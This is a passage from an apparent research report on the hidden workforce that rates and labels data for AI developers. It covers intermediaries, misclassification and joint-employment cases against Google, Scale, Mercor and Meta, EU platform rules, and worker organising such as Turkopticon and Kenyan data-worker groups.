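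Developers may want a specialist's past work as well as her opinion. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ says that OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload real files from their current and former jobs, including spreadsheets, presentations and code. Such files show how professionals work, which is what a model needs to learn. But many of the files presumably belong to an employer. A contractor who signed a confidentiality agreement to get the job could break an earlier one with an employer by uploading them, and much of the legal risk might fall on her.

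High pay matters most because it makes leaving easier. Someone with a salary elsewhere can turn down a project that captures her screen every minute, but someone who needs the money this week probably cannot. A worker with another job may also have her own reasons to stay hidden. For example, a lawyer who grades briefs in the evening may find a code name convenient because she doesn't want her firm to know that she is helping to build its future competitor.

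None of these accounts is about Surge AI, and one worker cannot represent Mercor's 30,000 workers. But the accounts show that a company can pay for expertise, and even admire it, without giving the expert any say over who watches her.

### What intermediaries do well

Few developers could easily manage without intermediaries. A developer that needs forty geophysicists for three weeks would have to find them, check their qualifications, draw up contracts under the laws of several countries and pay them in several currencies. After the three weeks, it would no longer need them. An intermediary can spread that effort across many clients.

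An intermediary can also give workers projects from several clients. When Sama ended its contract with OpenAI, it moved most of the labellers to other projects. They lost the $70 bonus, and some others lost their jobs, but a freelancer working directly for OpenAI would have had no other project to move to.

Kenya's national AI strategy, quoted in Fairwork's (2025) report on Sama, presents AI work as a remedy for youth unemployment. President Ruto has promised a million jobs in services that depend on information technology, and favours outsourcing companies such as Sama. The report also mentions that workers at Sama and similar companies have alleged unfair dismissal, harm to their mental health and conditions associated with a risk of forced labour. These jobs may still be better than the alternatives in Nairobi, but that does not justify the conditions, which Sama had $12.50 an hour to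 improve.

Flexible hours suit some people well. Scale told SOMO that its contributors on Remotasks choose when and how much they work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* begins with John, who lived in Brighton and wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature when he saw an advertisement for training language models. He had a clear reason to prefer this work to a fixed shift. People who stay up until 3 a.m. in case a good task appears formally have the same freedom, but they benefit much less from it.

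Some intermediaries also provide support that freelancers would have to arrange for themselves. Appen says it offers wellness services on demand to people on sensitive projects. Sama listed counselling, nursing and full meals among its benefits. Its labellers complained mostly that they had no time to see a counsellor, so a lower work target might have helped them more than another counsellor.

An intermediary can also refuse a client's work. After its East African staff raised concerns, Sama stopped the image project it was doing for OpenAI. A freelancer who objected could have lost the job. But OpenAI's contracts were small, and a supplier that depends on one client for 48 per cent of its revenue would find it far harder to refuse.

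A contractor could provide all these benefits and still tell clients what it pays workers, tell workers who the client is, and let workers complain to the client. Brookings reports that subcontracted data workers often have no clear way to raise a grievance. This is strange in a business that can trace a single wrong label to the person who made it.

### The form of invisibility at each link

Star and Strauss's idea of a commodity bought at a distance best describes the relationship between developer and worker. The developer receives judgements and a few numbers about them, and may never meet the workers. But its ignorance is partly a choice, since Amazon's screening shows that buyers can get information about a supplier's staff.

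In an outsourcing office, managers can see the workers. At Sama they could also count the passages the labellers handled, but the count did not include the effort of reading such material all day. That effort is background work, like much of nursing. The monthly bonus of about $70 shows that Sama partly recognised the strain, but it left the targets in place.

A platform comes closer to treating its workers as non-persons. While working under constant monitoring, Salomons interacted only with an algorithm. An evaluator of AI writing at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic told the union CWA, "I am treated like a robot". The closest case in Star and Strauss is a household that secretly taped its maid's conversations, whereas Scale publishes a notice about its screenshots.

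The contractor's own staff do much of the articulation work, such as filling shifts, interpreting unclear instructions and replacing people who leave. The developer sees little of this work but pays for it, and it accounts for part of the gap between Sama's price and its labellers' wages. On a platform, raters do more of this work themselves, searching for tasks and sorting out payment problems in their own time.

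Star and Strauss have no term for how much the worker can see of the employer. The maid in their example knew whose house she was cleaning, but a rater who knows the developer only as "the client" cannot find out what it paid for her work or decide whether to help it. If something goes wrong, she may not know which company to hold responsible.

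## Who is legally responsible for raters hired through contractors

Which company a rater can hold responsible depends on whether the law treats her as an employee or an independent contractor and, if an intermediary hired her, whether it also treats the developer as her employer.

### Two questions about status

A freelance translator sets her own prices, works for several clients and passes jobs to a colleague when she is busy. Few people would call any of those clients her employer. In the evenings she rates chatbot answers for a platform that sets her pay, times each task, takes screenshots of her work and can close her account. She still chooses her hours, and the platform's contract may call her independent, but in this job she looks much more like an employee. If she is legally an employee, the platform has misclassified her.

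The question of joint employment also comes up in ordinary jobs, such as when a cleaning company hires a man to clean a bank's offices. If the bank only pays for clean floors, the cleaning company is his sole employer. If the bank also fixes his wage, sets his shifts and can have him dismissed, a court may hold that he has two employers. In data work, the developer is in the bank's position.

In California, employers must give employees a minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks, repay their business expenses and keep accurate payroll records. Independent contractors have none of these protections, as Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains. A platform may have logged every minute that a rater spent waiting. If she is a contractor, however, it need not record those minutes as working time and no minimum wage applies, so a labour inspector could find nothing in the log to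 enforce.

The possible answers to the two questions lead to very different results, shown here in simplified form for the United States:

| Legal status | Who owes the minimum wage | Who must bargain with a union |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Employee of the intermediary only | The intermediary | The intermediary, which may depend on the developer's price |
| Employee of both | Possibly both | Both |

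American wage law and union law use different tests for joint employment, so an AI developer might have to bargain with raters hired through a contractor without owing them back pay.

If the law does not treat any company as the rater's employer, her work is legally invisible, even though everyone involved may know she does it. This is the clearest example of what Hatton called a legal mechanism of invisibility.

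### Google's raters

The people who assess Google's search results and AI answers have worked for contractors including Appen, Telus and GlobalLogic. Many are employees of these firms, so the main dispute is whether Google shares responsibility for them. Employees may still receive few benefits. In the survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid.

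In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some of them suspected retaliation. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, because projects of this kind often shrink without warning.

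In February 2025, months before those dismissals, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections and hears complaints of unfair treatment. The union alleged that workers had suffered retaliation for acting together and that company rules discouraged them from doing so. The case was still open in December 2025. The docket, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), names GlobalLogic and its Japanese parent company but not Google, so even a complete victory for the union would not settle whether Google employs its raters.

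The Board has answered that question for two other groups of Google's contract staff. One group, which worked on YouTube Music, voted 41 to 0 in April 2023 to join the union. Google argued that it had too little control over them to be a joint employer, but the Board disagreed. Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* (2024) explains that an employer cannot appeal directly against a decision about an election, so Google refused to bargain to bring the case back. The Board ruled in January 2024 that the refusal was illegal. By then Google's contract with the workers' direct employer, Cognizant, had nearly ended, and a year later an appeals court set the Board's order aside because there was no longer anything to bargain about.

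The other group is writers, analysts and similar staff who create content for Google. They work for Accenture Flex, a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture. They voted 26 to 2 for the union. In November 2024 the Board decided by two votes to one that Google had enough control to be their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024). Google again refused to bargain, and on 8 April 2026 the Board ordered it to do so.

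A Google spokesperson said the company does not object to the union but should not be involved because it is not these workers' employer (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*). The Alphabet Workers Union replies that many such staff work only for Google, although someone else pays them.

Google told the Board that it had not maintained wage or benefit standards for Accenture Flex since July 2024, and that those standards had been a critical reason for calling it a joint employer. The Board did not consider whether this changed anything, because Google had not mentioned it before the November 2024 decision. But the argument shows that the law creates a perverse incentive. A client that insists on decent pay at its suppliers creates evidence that it controls pay, so it can strengthen its defence by no longer insisting. A rule that made clients liable for their suppliers'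 unpaid wages, regardless of control, would remove this incentive.

The 2026 order is also weaker than the headlines suggested. In NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026), two of the three members note that they had no part in the earlier decision and find only that Google has raised nothing new that it may litigate at this stage. The order requires Google to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and it gives the workers no compensation for the years of delay. One member, David Prouty, would have included it. Within two weeks Google and the union had each asked a different federal appeals court to review the order. The choice of court may decide the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026).

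A final victory for the writers would help raters but wouldn't settle their case, because the Board looks at how much control a company has over a particular group. Google writes the guidelines its search raters follow, which is useful evidence for the union, but evidence about pay, hours and dismissal would probably count for more. For instance, it would matter a great deal whether Google or Appen set the 29-hour weekly limit for Appen's raters.

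### Scale, Surge and Mercor

Suits against the newer data companies mostly concern misclassification. California has an unusually strict rule, the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, a company must prove all three of these things:

- The worker is free from its control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
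- The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A company whose business is selling labelled data will struggle to show that labelling falls outside that business. Monitoring also makes the first condition hard to meet. Steve McKinney, a former worker who sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleged that Scale took regular screenshots, docked pay when a task ran past its time estimate and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

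Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, the money is for people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The settlement does not pay Filipinos who did the same tasks on Remotasks. If 10,000 eligible workers took equal shares, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

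The settlement also means that no judge has decided whether Scale's contributors are employees. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports a more useful outcome from October 2026, in which a staffing app for delivery drivers paid only $2.3 million but agreed to treat all its California workers as employees. The city of San Francisco brought that case, and a public authority can give more weight to a company's future conduct than to the size of the payment.

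The federal government has not taken on this role with Scale. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company, Gazetteer SF reported. According to the same article, a former full-time employee sued Scale, alleging that its time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls and that managers discouraged her from recording overtime. If she is right, an employee's hours can also go unrecorded, though she at least has a legal claim to be paid for them.

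Surge AI faces a similar suit in California. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that an annotator sued in May 2025, alleging that the company deliberately misclassified workers and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". The suit has no known ruling or settlement.

The claim against Mercor is much larger, covering more than 30,000 workers whom the company allegedly called contractors to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The plaintiff sued in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

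That request may matter more than any argument about status. Agreements to use an arbitrator, who is a private judge, often require each worker to bring a separate claim, and few people would pursue a few hundred dollars alone. The hearings are usually closed, so a worker who won might set no precedent, and her colleagues might never hear of it.

The legal status of specialist raters is harder to determine because California exempts some licensed professionals, including practising lawyers, from the ABC test and applies an older, more flexible test to them. A court would have to decide whether a lawyer who grades a chatbot's briefs is practising law. It would be odd to say she is, since she has no client in the case and the case may be invented.

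### The case for contractor status

Scale defends its model as a source of flexible work, which many raters do want. The law allows both flexibility and a minimum wage, since an employer may let employees choose their hours. But a company that had to pay for slow or idle hours would probably limit them. It might set shifts and hire fewer people, and a student who wants to work two hours on a Sunday would be among the first to lose work.

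Companies can also point to how irregular the work is. If Oskarina Fuentes spends an hour watching all five of her platforms for tasks, it is hard to say which of them should pay for that hour. This is a real problem, but it is mostly about how to divide the cost of waiting, all of which falls on Fuentes when she is classed as a contractor.

A third defence is that checking the quality of work is not the same as controlling the worker. A magazine may edit a freelance article heavily without becoming the writer's employer. The argument is fair when a platform rejects a bad rubric, but less persuasive when the platform also decides how many minutes the rubric should take and watches the worker's screen.

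Kartikey Pradhan, a partner at the law firm Kaufman Dolowich, said more bluntly that AI start-ups use contractors "to, basically, cut costs". Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, 'Hidden Workforce'* (2026) reports that Pradhan expects more such suits in California. Saving money is a legitimate reason to hire a contractor, but it doesn't change the status of a worker who is legally an employee.

### Meta and Sama in Kenya

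The most ambitious attempt to hold a technology company responsible for an intermediary's workers is in Kenya, where content moderators reviewed Facebook posts for Meta in the Nairobi office of its contractor Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022 over the conditions there. In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued over their dismissal. The group, which later grew to about 185, also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama workers.

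Meta answered that it was a foreign company with no operations in Kenya and that it did not employ the moderators. The courts have treated these two arguments very differently.

The moderators have so far won on jurisdiction. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, as JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases. The larger group of moderators was by then seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

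The moderators won an early ruling on who employed them, but it has not held up so well. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that on 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta "owned the job" and was the principal employer, with Sama merely its agent. Ongaya reasoned that Meta provided the virtual workspace and imposed the "operational requirements and standards of performance", as quoted in Nairobi Law Monthly's *Blow to Meta as court rules in favour of content moderators*. Another reason for the finding, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws, was that the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. The judge ordered psychological care for them and told Kenyan authorities to review the law on digital work, according to Mc Laughlin's *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (2023).

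But this was an interim ruling, made before a trial. The Court of Appeal later criticised the orders that extended the moderators' contracts and provided medical care. The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* quotes the judges' objection that extending the contracts could redefine the parties' rights while they were still disputing whether an employment relationship existed. So the 2023 ruling shows how a Kenyan judge might reason, but whether Meta was the moderators' employer is still a matter for trial.

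Motaung has now waited more than four years for that trial, and it seems no closer. The two sides tried mediation in 2023, but it failed. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in both cases, as Capital News reported in *Kenya* (2026). In August, 30 former moderators brought a new claim against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

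The ordinary duties of an employer still fall on Sama. When Meta ended a contract with Sama in April 2026, Sama had to give 1,108 people notice of redundancy under Kenya's Employment Act. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work going.

The Kenyan government knows about these workers and wants more such jobs. A state in that position may decline to protect workers because it knows how many there are. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* ("Opaque deals between Nairobi and big tech"), write that the litigation was brought to the president's attention.

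### From moderators to raters

Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators, thinks the June 2023 reasoning could also apply to OpenAI if a trial court confirms it. This is plausible for some raters, because a person who judges answers only for one developer, in its own software and under its rules, is in much the same position as a Facebook moderator.

The argument that the developer is the employer weakens as the intermediary does more. On Outlier, Scale provides the workspace and monitors the raters, so Ongaya's reasoning might make Scale the employer and leave the developer out. A rater who serves three unnamed clients in a month would struggle to say which of them owned her job. Even the Sama workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI have a less certain case, because OpenAI denies having set their productivity targets and a court would want to know who did.

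The moderators, whom Meta denies employing, also worked in an office, and this helped bring Meta before a Kenyan court in a separate suit. In that suit, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba explains that the High Court accepted the case partly because Facebook's content was being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when they filed it. It would be harder to bring a developer before a Kenyan court if its Kenyan raters worked from home through a platform registered in California.

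### New rules for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) addresses misclassification more directly than any of these suits. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, national courts must presume that the platform employs her unless it proves otherwise. Each country's law determines what counts as control. Countries need not apply the presumption to tax or social security, and for contracts already in force on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

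That was also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. If a government misses the deadline, a rater generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, if the platform organises the work for a customer and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier appears to fit this description. An outsourcing office with ordinary supervisors may not, but its staff are usually employees already.

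Some of the rules protect workers even if they really are self-employed. A platform must tell them what its automated systems monitor and which decisions those systems make or support. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand a written reason and a review. This would have helped the Outlier worker who lost three months to what looked like an automatic error. Platforms may not collect data on private conversations or while a person is not working, so screenshots that capture a private message could break the rules. Platforms may still check that a worker's face matches an identity document.

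Platforms must also tell authorities how many people regularly work through them, the terms, hours and average income of those workers, and which intermediaries the platforms use. No government has had such figures for raters. The figures give the state its own indicator of the work, in Star and Strauss's sense, however the courts rule on employment status.

The directive answers much of the question about contractors but very little of the one about developers. If a platform hires through a staffing agency, the agency's workers must have the same protection as those the platform hires directly, and a state may make the two firms jointly liable. In a chain that runs from OpenAI to Scale to an agency to a rater, those two firms are Scale and the agency. OpenAI is the customer, and the presumption of employment does not make it an employer.

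It also covers only people who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based. An American platform must therefore obey it for a rater in Milan, but a European platform need not for a rater in Nairobi.

The International Labour Organization's treaty of June 2026 could help the rater in Nairobi only if Kenya ratifies it. Even then, Kenya would decide under its own law who is in an employment relationship and so is guaranteed a minimum wage. A government that wants outsourcing jobs could ratify the treaty, classify raters as self-employed and leave their pay much as it was.

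## Whether publicity and organising have helped raters

Courts and governments move slowly, so workers and their supporters have also tried to improve data work through publicity and organising. The longest-running attempt is Turkopticon, a website and browser extension that Irani and the programmer Six Silberman launched in January 2009. It gave workers information about clients, whereas most campaigns about invisible work try to make workers visible to the public.

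### Reviewing the client

In 2008, Irani and Silberman posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers to propose a bill of rights. *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) lists recurring complaints, such as arbitrary refusals to pay, late payment, impossible time limits and clients who ignored messages. Clients could see each worker's approval rating, but workers had no similar record of clients.

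Workers who installed the Turkopticon extension saw other workers' ratings beside each client's name in the task list. The ratings, out of five, covered generosity of pay, fairness in accepting work, speed of payment and communication. Workers could also read written reviews before taking a task. The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

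Silberman and Irani (2016) report in *Operating an Employer Reputation System* that workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients by January 2016. About 20,000 people visited the site each month, but only about 1,000 wrote reviews. A dozen or so of those reviewers wrote more than 50 each.

The best evidence on whether the reviews were useful comes from two experiments in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2015). In one, a worker did tasks without knowing the clients' reputations. The worker would have earned 40 per cent more by working only for the well-reviewed clients. In the other, the researchers varied the client's reputation and found that clients with good reputations got work twice as fast as those with bad ones, and of the same quality.

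A good reputation was therefore worth having, and some clients knew it. One told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation made it practically impossible to attract people who would do good work. But it was too easy to get a bad reputation, because an unrepaired technical fault could bring a string of angry reviews.

The 40 per cent is a difference between clients, not a rise in what Mechanical Turk paid. Good clients post a limited number of tasks, so if all workers read the same reviews, more of them compete for those tasks and some still take the bad ones. Silberman and Irani compared surveys from 2008 and 2013 and concluded that not much had changed for workers.

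### Stories about saviours and sweatshops

Journalists liked Turkopticon and wrote 15 articles about it between 2009 and 2015. One headline called the extension "Union 2.0". Workers who discussed the coverage on their forums noticed that the story was always much the same, with one group of technologists building a digital sweatshop and another arriving to fix it.

Irani and Silberman agreed with the workers and named the problem the "design savior complex". The articles barely mentioned the forums where workers had long taught one another and warned about bad clients. Workers had even been maintaining Turkopticon. In 2013 its founders discovered that a user called Miku was running a copy of the site for times when their server was too slow. When a start-up offered to buy Turkopticon, the founders refused because workers had written the reviews that made it valuable.

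The sweatshop stories had a worse effect, according to Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation. Journalists reported earnings of $1 or $2 an hour to shock their readers, but some readers came to Mechanical Turk as new clients expecting to pay that little. Milland was well placed to notice these clients, though nobody counted them. The articles also described the work as mindless, which made the low pay look reasonable.

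Irani and Silberman stopped helping journalists who would not speak to workers. They also came to think that showing workers' creativity was not enough, since this does not explain why most of the money goes to someone else. In *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure*, they wrote that Turkopticon "was never meant to be a solution" to crowdsourcing's problems.

### From reviews to demands

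After ten years, the reviews had not led to any organised campaign against the policies that workers complained about. Irani felt that Amazon was taking advantage of Turkopticon, because volunteers were looking after Amazon's workers for free. In *Turkopticon*, Irani (2025) describes how workers began taking over the project in 2019. The founders held a series of workshops and invited everyone who had ever contributed to the project. About forty workers took part, and some formed a committee to run it. Outside supporters still help with the software, but only workers vote on important decisions.

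In a 2020 survey, workers overwhelmingly agreed that "mass rejections" had to stop. A client who rejects a whole batch of work pays nothing for it and can keep the results. Sherry Stanley, the first worker to become Turkopticon's lead organiser, did about 80 simple tasks for one client and later found that the client had rejected them all. Neither the client nor Amazon answered her messages.

Rejected work may harm a worker more by lowering her approval rating than through the lost pay. Suppose she has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and a client then rejects 80. Her rating falls from 100 per cent to 1,000/1,080, or 92.6 per cent. Many clients require at least 95 per cent, so she loses access to their tasks until she has 520 more approvals. The same 80 rejections would leave someone with 100,000 approved tasks at 99.9 per cent.

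The organisers proposed that when a client rejects everything, only ten rejections a day should affect a worker's rating. The newer worker would then have a rating of 99 per cent. Clients could still reject bad work, and the organisers acknowledged that some workers deserved rejections.

The organisers collected a few thousand signatures and took a worker whose rating had collapsed to a meeting with Amazon, so that its staff would see a person affected by the policy. After three years Amazon had promised nothing. Krista Pawloski, one of the organisers, said Amazon admitted the rejections were unfair but claimed it could not remove them from workers' records.

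In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected workers' submissions for all 70,000 of its tasks, which paid a cent each. Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were a mistake but would not compensate the workers for their lost pay or damaged ratings. The pay came to only about $700, so Amazon may have been more worried about setting a precedent than about the money. One of Amazon's representatives asked the organisers what name AI Insights was now using.

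Here the workers met Amazon's staff, explained the harm and got them to agree that it was unfair, but Amazon did not change the policy. This is strong evidence against the idea that a company will change its terms once it sees the people those terms hurt.

Turkopticon's organisers have had more success with individual cases. They set up a way to help workers whose accounts Amazon suspended by mistake, and they send Amazon a weekly report on bad clients. This work matters a great deal to someone who gets her account back, but it also means that Turkopticon still does some of Amazon's customer service.

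Mechanical Turk workers also face obstacles that an ordinary union does not. American competition law treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so workers who agree on a minimum price may be accused of price fixing. Organisers lose earnings for every hour they spend on a campaign. Workers who speak up may also face retaliation. After one worker left bad reviews of a client and complained to its research ethics board, the client found out her real name and threatened to report her to the authorities for harassment.

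### What followed the Nairobi reporting

Perrigo's article about Sama and OpenAI appeared in January 2023, but Sama had decided to end its work for OpenAI almost a year earlier. In February 2022, an earlier TIME investigation described the conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

Four employees told Perrigo they had heard that the February investigation prompted the decision. Sama blamed OpenAI's request for illegal categories of image. Both could be true, since Sama was already in the news for its treatment of moderators and had good reason to avoid a second scandal. The labellers had mixed feelings. When Sama told them it did not want to expose them to such material again, some replied that the work was how they supported their families.

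The 2022 investigation also led to the clearest improvement in pay. Within weeks, TIME reported that Sama would raise its Facebook moderators' wages by 30 to 50 per cent. But on 10 January 2023, eight days before the OpenAI article, Sama announced that it was ending all work with sensitive content, including the Facebook contract. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. The OpenAI article's publication cannot have caused the announcement, though Sama may have known the article was coming.

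The article brought much wider attention to the people behind ChatGPT, and it probably helped organisers. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. The article did not start the movement, since Daniel Motaung had sued Meta and Sama eight months before it was published.

In Nairobi, data work hardly needed publicity. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that a giant sign outside Sama's office read "THE SOUL OF AI" for years. On the way to interview a data labeller, Koebler mentioned the appointment to the Uber driver, who said she did data labelling too.

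### Workers as researchers and organisers

Some projects now let workers decide what outsiders learn about them. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers investigate their own workplaces. They interview colleagues and choose the subject and format. The project's website lists 19 of these workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. Oskarina Fuentes made an animation about unpaid time on platforms. Kauna Malgwi, a clinical psychologist who used to be a moderator, designed a mental health programme for data workers.

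Giving workers control over the research can change what it covers. Alexis Chávez chose to write about Amazon paying Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards, which workers in Venezuela have to exchange for usable money. An outsider asking about hourly pay could easily miss this. A more recent contributor, Susana Opazo in Chile, films her own housework to train robots. Housework is the original example of invisible work, but here a company wants to see every movement.

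Miceli and Dinika, who helped run the Inquiry, describe its results as testimony from "agents of change" rather than victims. They say the Inquiry has helped workers form alliances across borders, such as one between Turkopticon and the African Content Moderators Union. This is the organisers' own assessment, and they give no examples of an employer raising pay in response.

Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job impersonating AI companions in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. The following month,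 Koebler wrote that data labellers still often earned just a few dollars a day.

The association also thinks that some publicity has harmed workers. In October 2026 it launched guidelines for researchers and journalists. According to ISOC Live's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026), they are a response to "recurring harms" that workers have suffered while taking part in investigations. The reporter gets a story from an interview, but a worker who describes her trauma may have to relive it and may break a confidentiality agreement. This is awkward for the literature on invisible labour, which depends on such interviews.

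The newest organisation, Data Workers United, is too recent to have won anything yet. It held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"), reports that it plans to spend two years building a global network, with training and support for labour disputes, and hopes to hold a congress in autumn 2027. DAIR and the Berlin group Superrr, which both campaign for data workers, support it, and a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds it.

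Workers at the launch asked for more visibility and recognition. One American said, "We are the intelligence, but we are invisible." This partly answers critics who see "invisible" as a Western consumer's view of other people's jobs. The practical advice, though, was about workers finding one another. A Venezuelan colleague told people whose contracts forbid them to discuss their work that breaking out of isolation mattered most.

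Data Workers United cites the German works councils at TikTok and the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus as an inspiration. German law gives these elected councils a say over technology that monitors staff, whether or not the public has heard of the workers. A freelancer on a platform usually has no works council, so she depends more on public pressure.

### Standards and scores

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies, has published guidance for developers that buy data work. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing a task before launching it, and giving workers a regular way to communicate. These recommendations address common complaints well, but they are voluntary, and nobody can check a developer's claim to follow them if it publishes neither its rates nor its suppliers.

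Fairwork's scores put more pressure on companies because outsiders award and publish them. A low score may have prompted Remotasks and Appen to cut unpaid time and Appen to raise its rates, but the companies could have had other reasons, such as keeping good workers. These changes also did not help people who had lost access to the work. Mophat Okinyi, a former labeller, describes in his contribution to the Inquiry how Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024.

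University researchers are clients too, and some have proposed rules for themselves. Nine people, including Chávez and Krystal Kauffman, Stanley's successor at Turkopticon, wrote the standards in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Guidelines for Ethical Data Work in Research* (2025). The underlying paper, *Ethics of Data Work*, notes that academic societies' codes of ethics rarely deal with data work. Universities could enforce such rules more easily than the Partnership on AI, because a researcher may need ethical approval before hiring anyone.

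### Who is exposed and who does the work

Star and Strauss warned that making work visible can give workers more to do and their managers more to monitor. The nurses who catalogued their tasks took that risk. These projects differ a good deal in how they distribute it:

| Measure | Who becomes more visible | Who does the extra work | What workers control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkopticon's reviews | Clients | Unpaid reviewers and moderators | What they write, though a client may still identify them |
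| News investigations | Workers and companies | Journalists and the workers they interview | Very little after publication |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | Workers and their employers | Workers, with researchers' help | The subject and the format |
| Fairwork's scores | Platforms | Researchers, platforms and workers who answer surveys | Their own answers, but not the score |

Turkopticon and Fairwork expose workers the least because they publish facts about companies. A worker can benefit from a review or a score without telling the public anything about herself. Another example of this approach is an online map by Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, which links technology companies and their intermediaries to data workers around the world. According to Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), it combines existing databases and news reports with Ma's own data.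 A rater might use it to guess who "the client" is, but not to find out what the client paid.

The Inquiry gives workers the most control, but it also takes the most time, and a personal story is harder to take back than a rating. Turkopticon's reviews were quicker to write, but the workers who wrote them already spent a third of their working time on unpaid activities. A developer could spare workers much of this effort by publishing its pay rates and suppliers.

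### Whether publicity drives work away

Publicity could also hurt raters by persuading companies to move the work where it attracts less attention. Some evidence supports this, mostly from content moderation. After Sama stopped moderating Facebook content, Meta used another contractor. In 2025 journalists found moderators working for Meta in Accra, Ghana, at a site the companies had not publicised. The Kenyan lawsuits may have mattered more than the press coverage, since they threatened to cost Meta $1.6 billion.

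A client can also hide its connection to a supplier without moving the work elsewhere. After TIME's 2022 investigation, a subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa asked Sama to remove evidence of their business relationship from its website. The work may have been decent, but outsiders could no longer see who was buying it.

The evidence about raters is weaker. Remotasks closed its African accounts 14 months after the OpenAI article, but its owner, Scale, had no part in Sama's contracts, so the timing proves little. Google ended its contract with Appen after raters won a pay rise, but that is just as inconclusive. A useful study would test whether suppliers that had appeared in the press lost more contracts than similar ones that had not.

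Publicity is even harder to blame for AI graders. Automatic grading is already so cheap and fast that developers would want it even if raters were paid badly and nobody had written about them. Higher wages do make it look cheaper by comparison, and a developer may also prefer it because it avoids the risk of raters talking to reporters.
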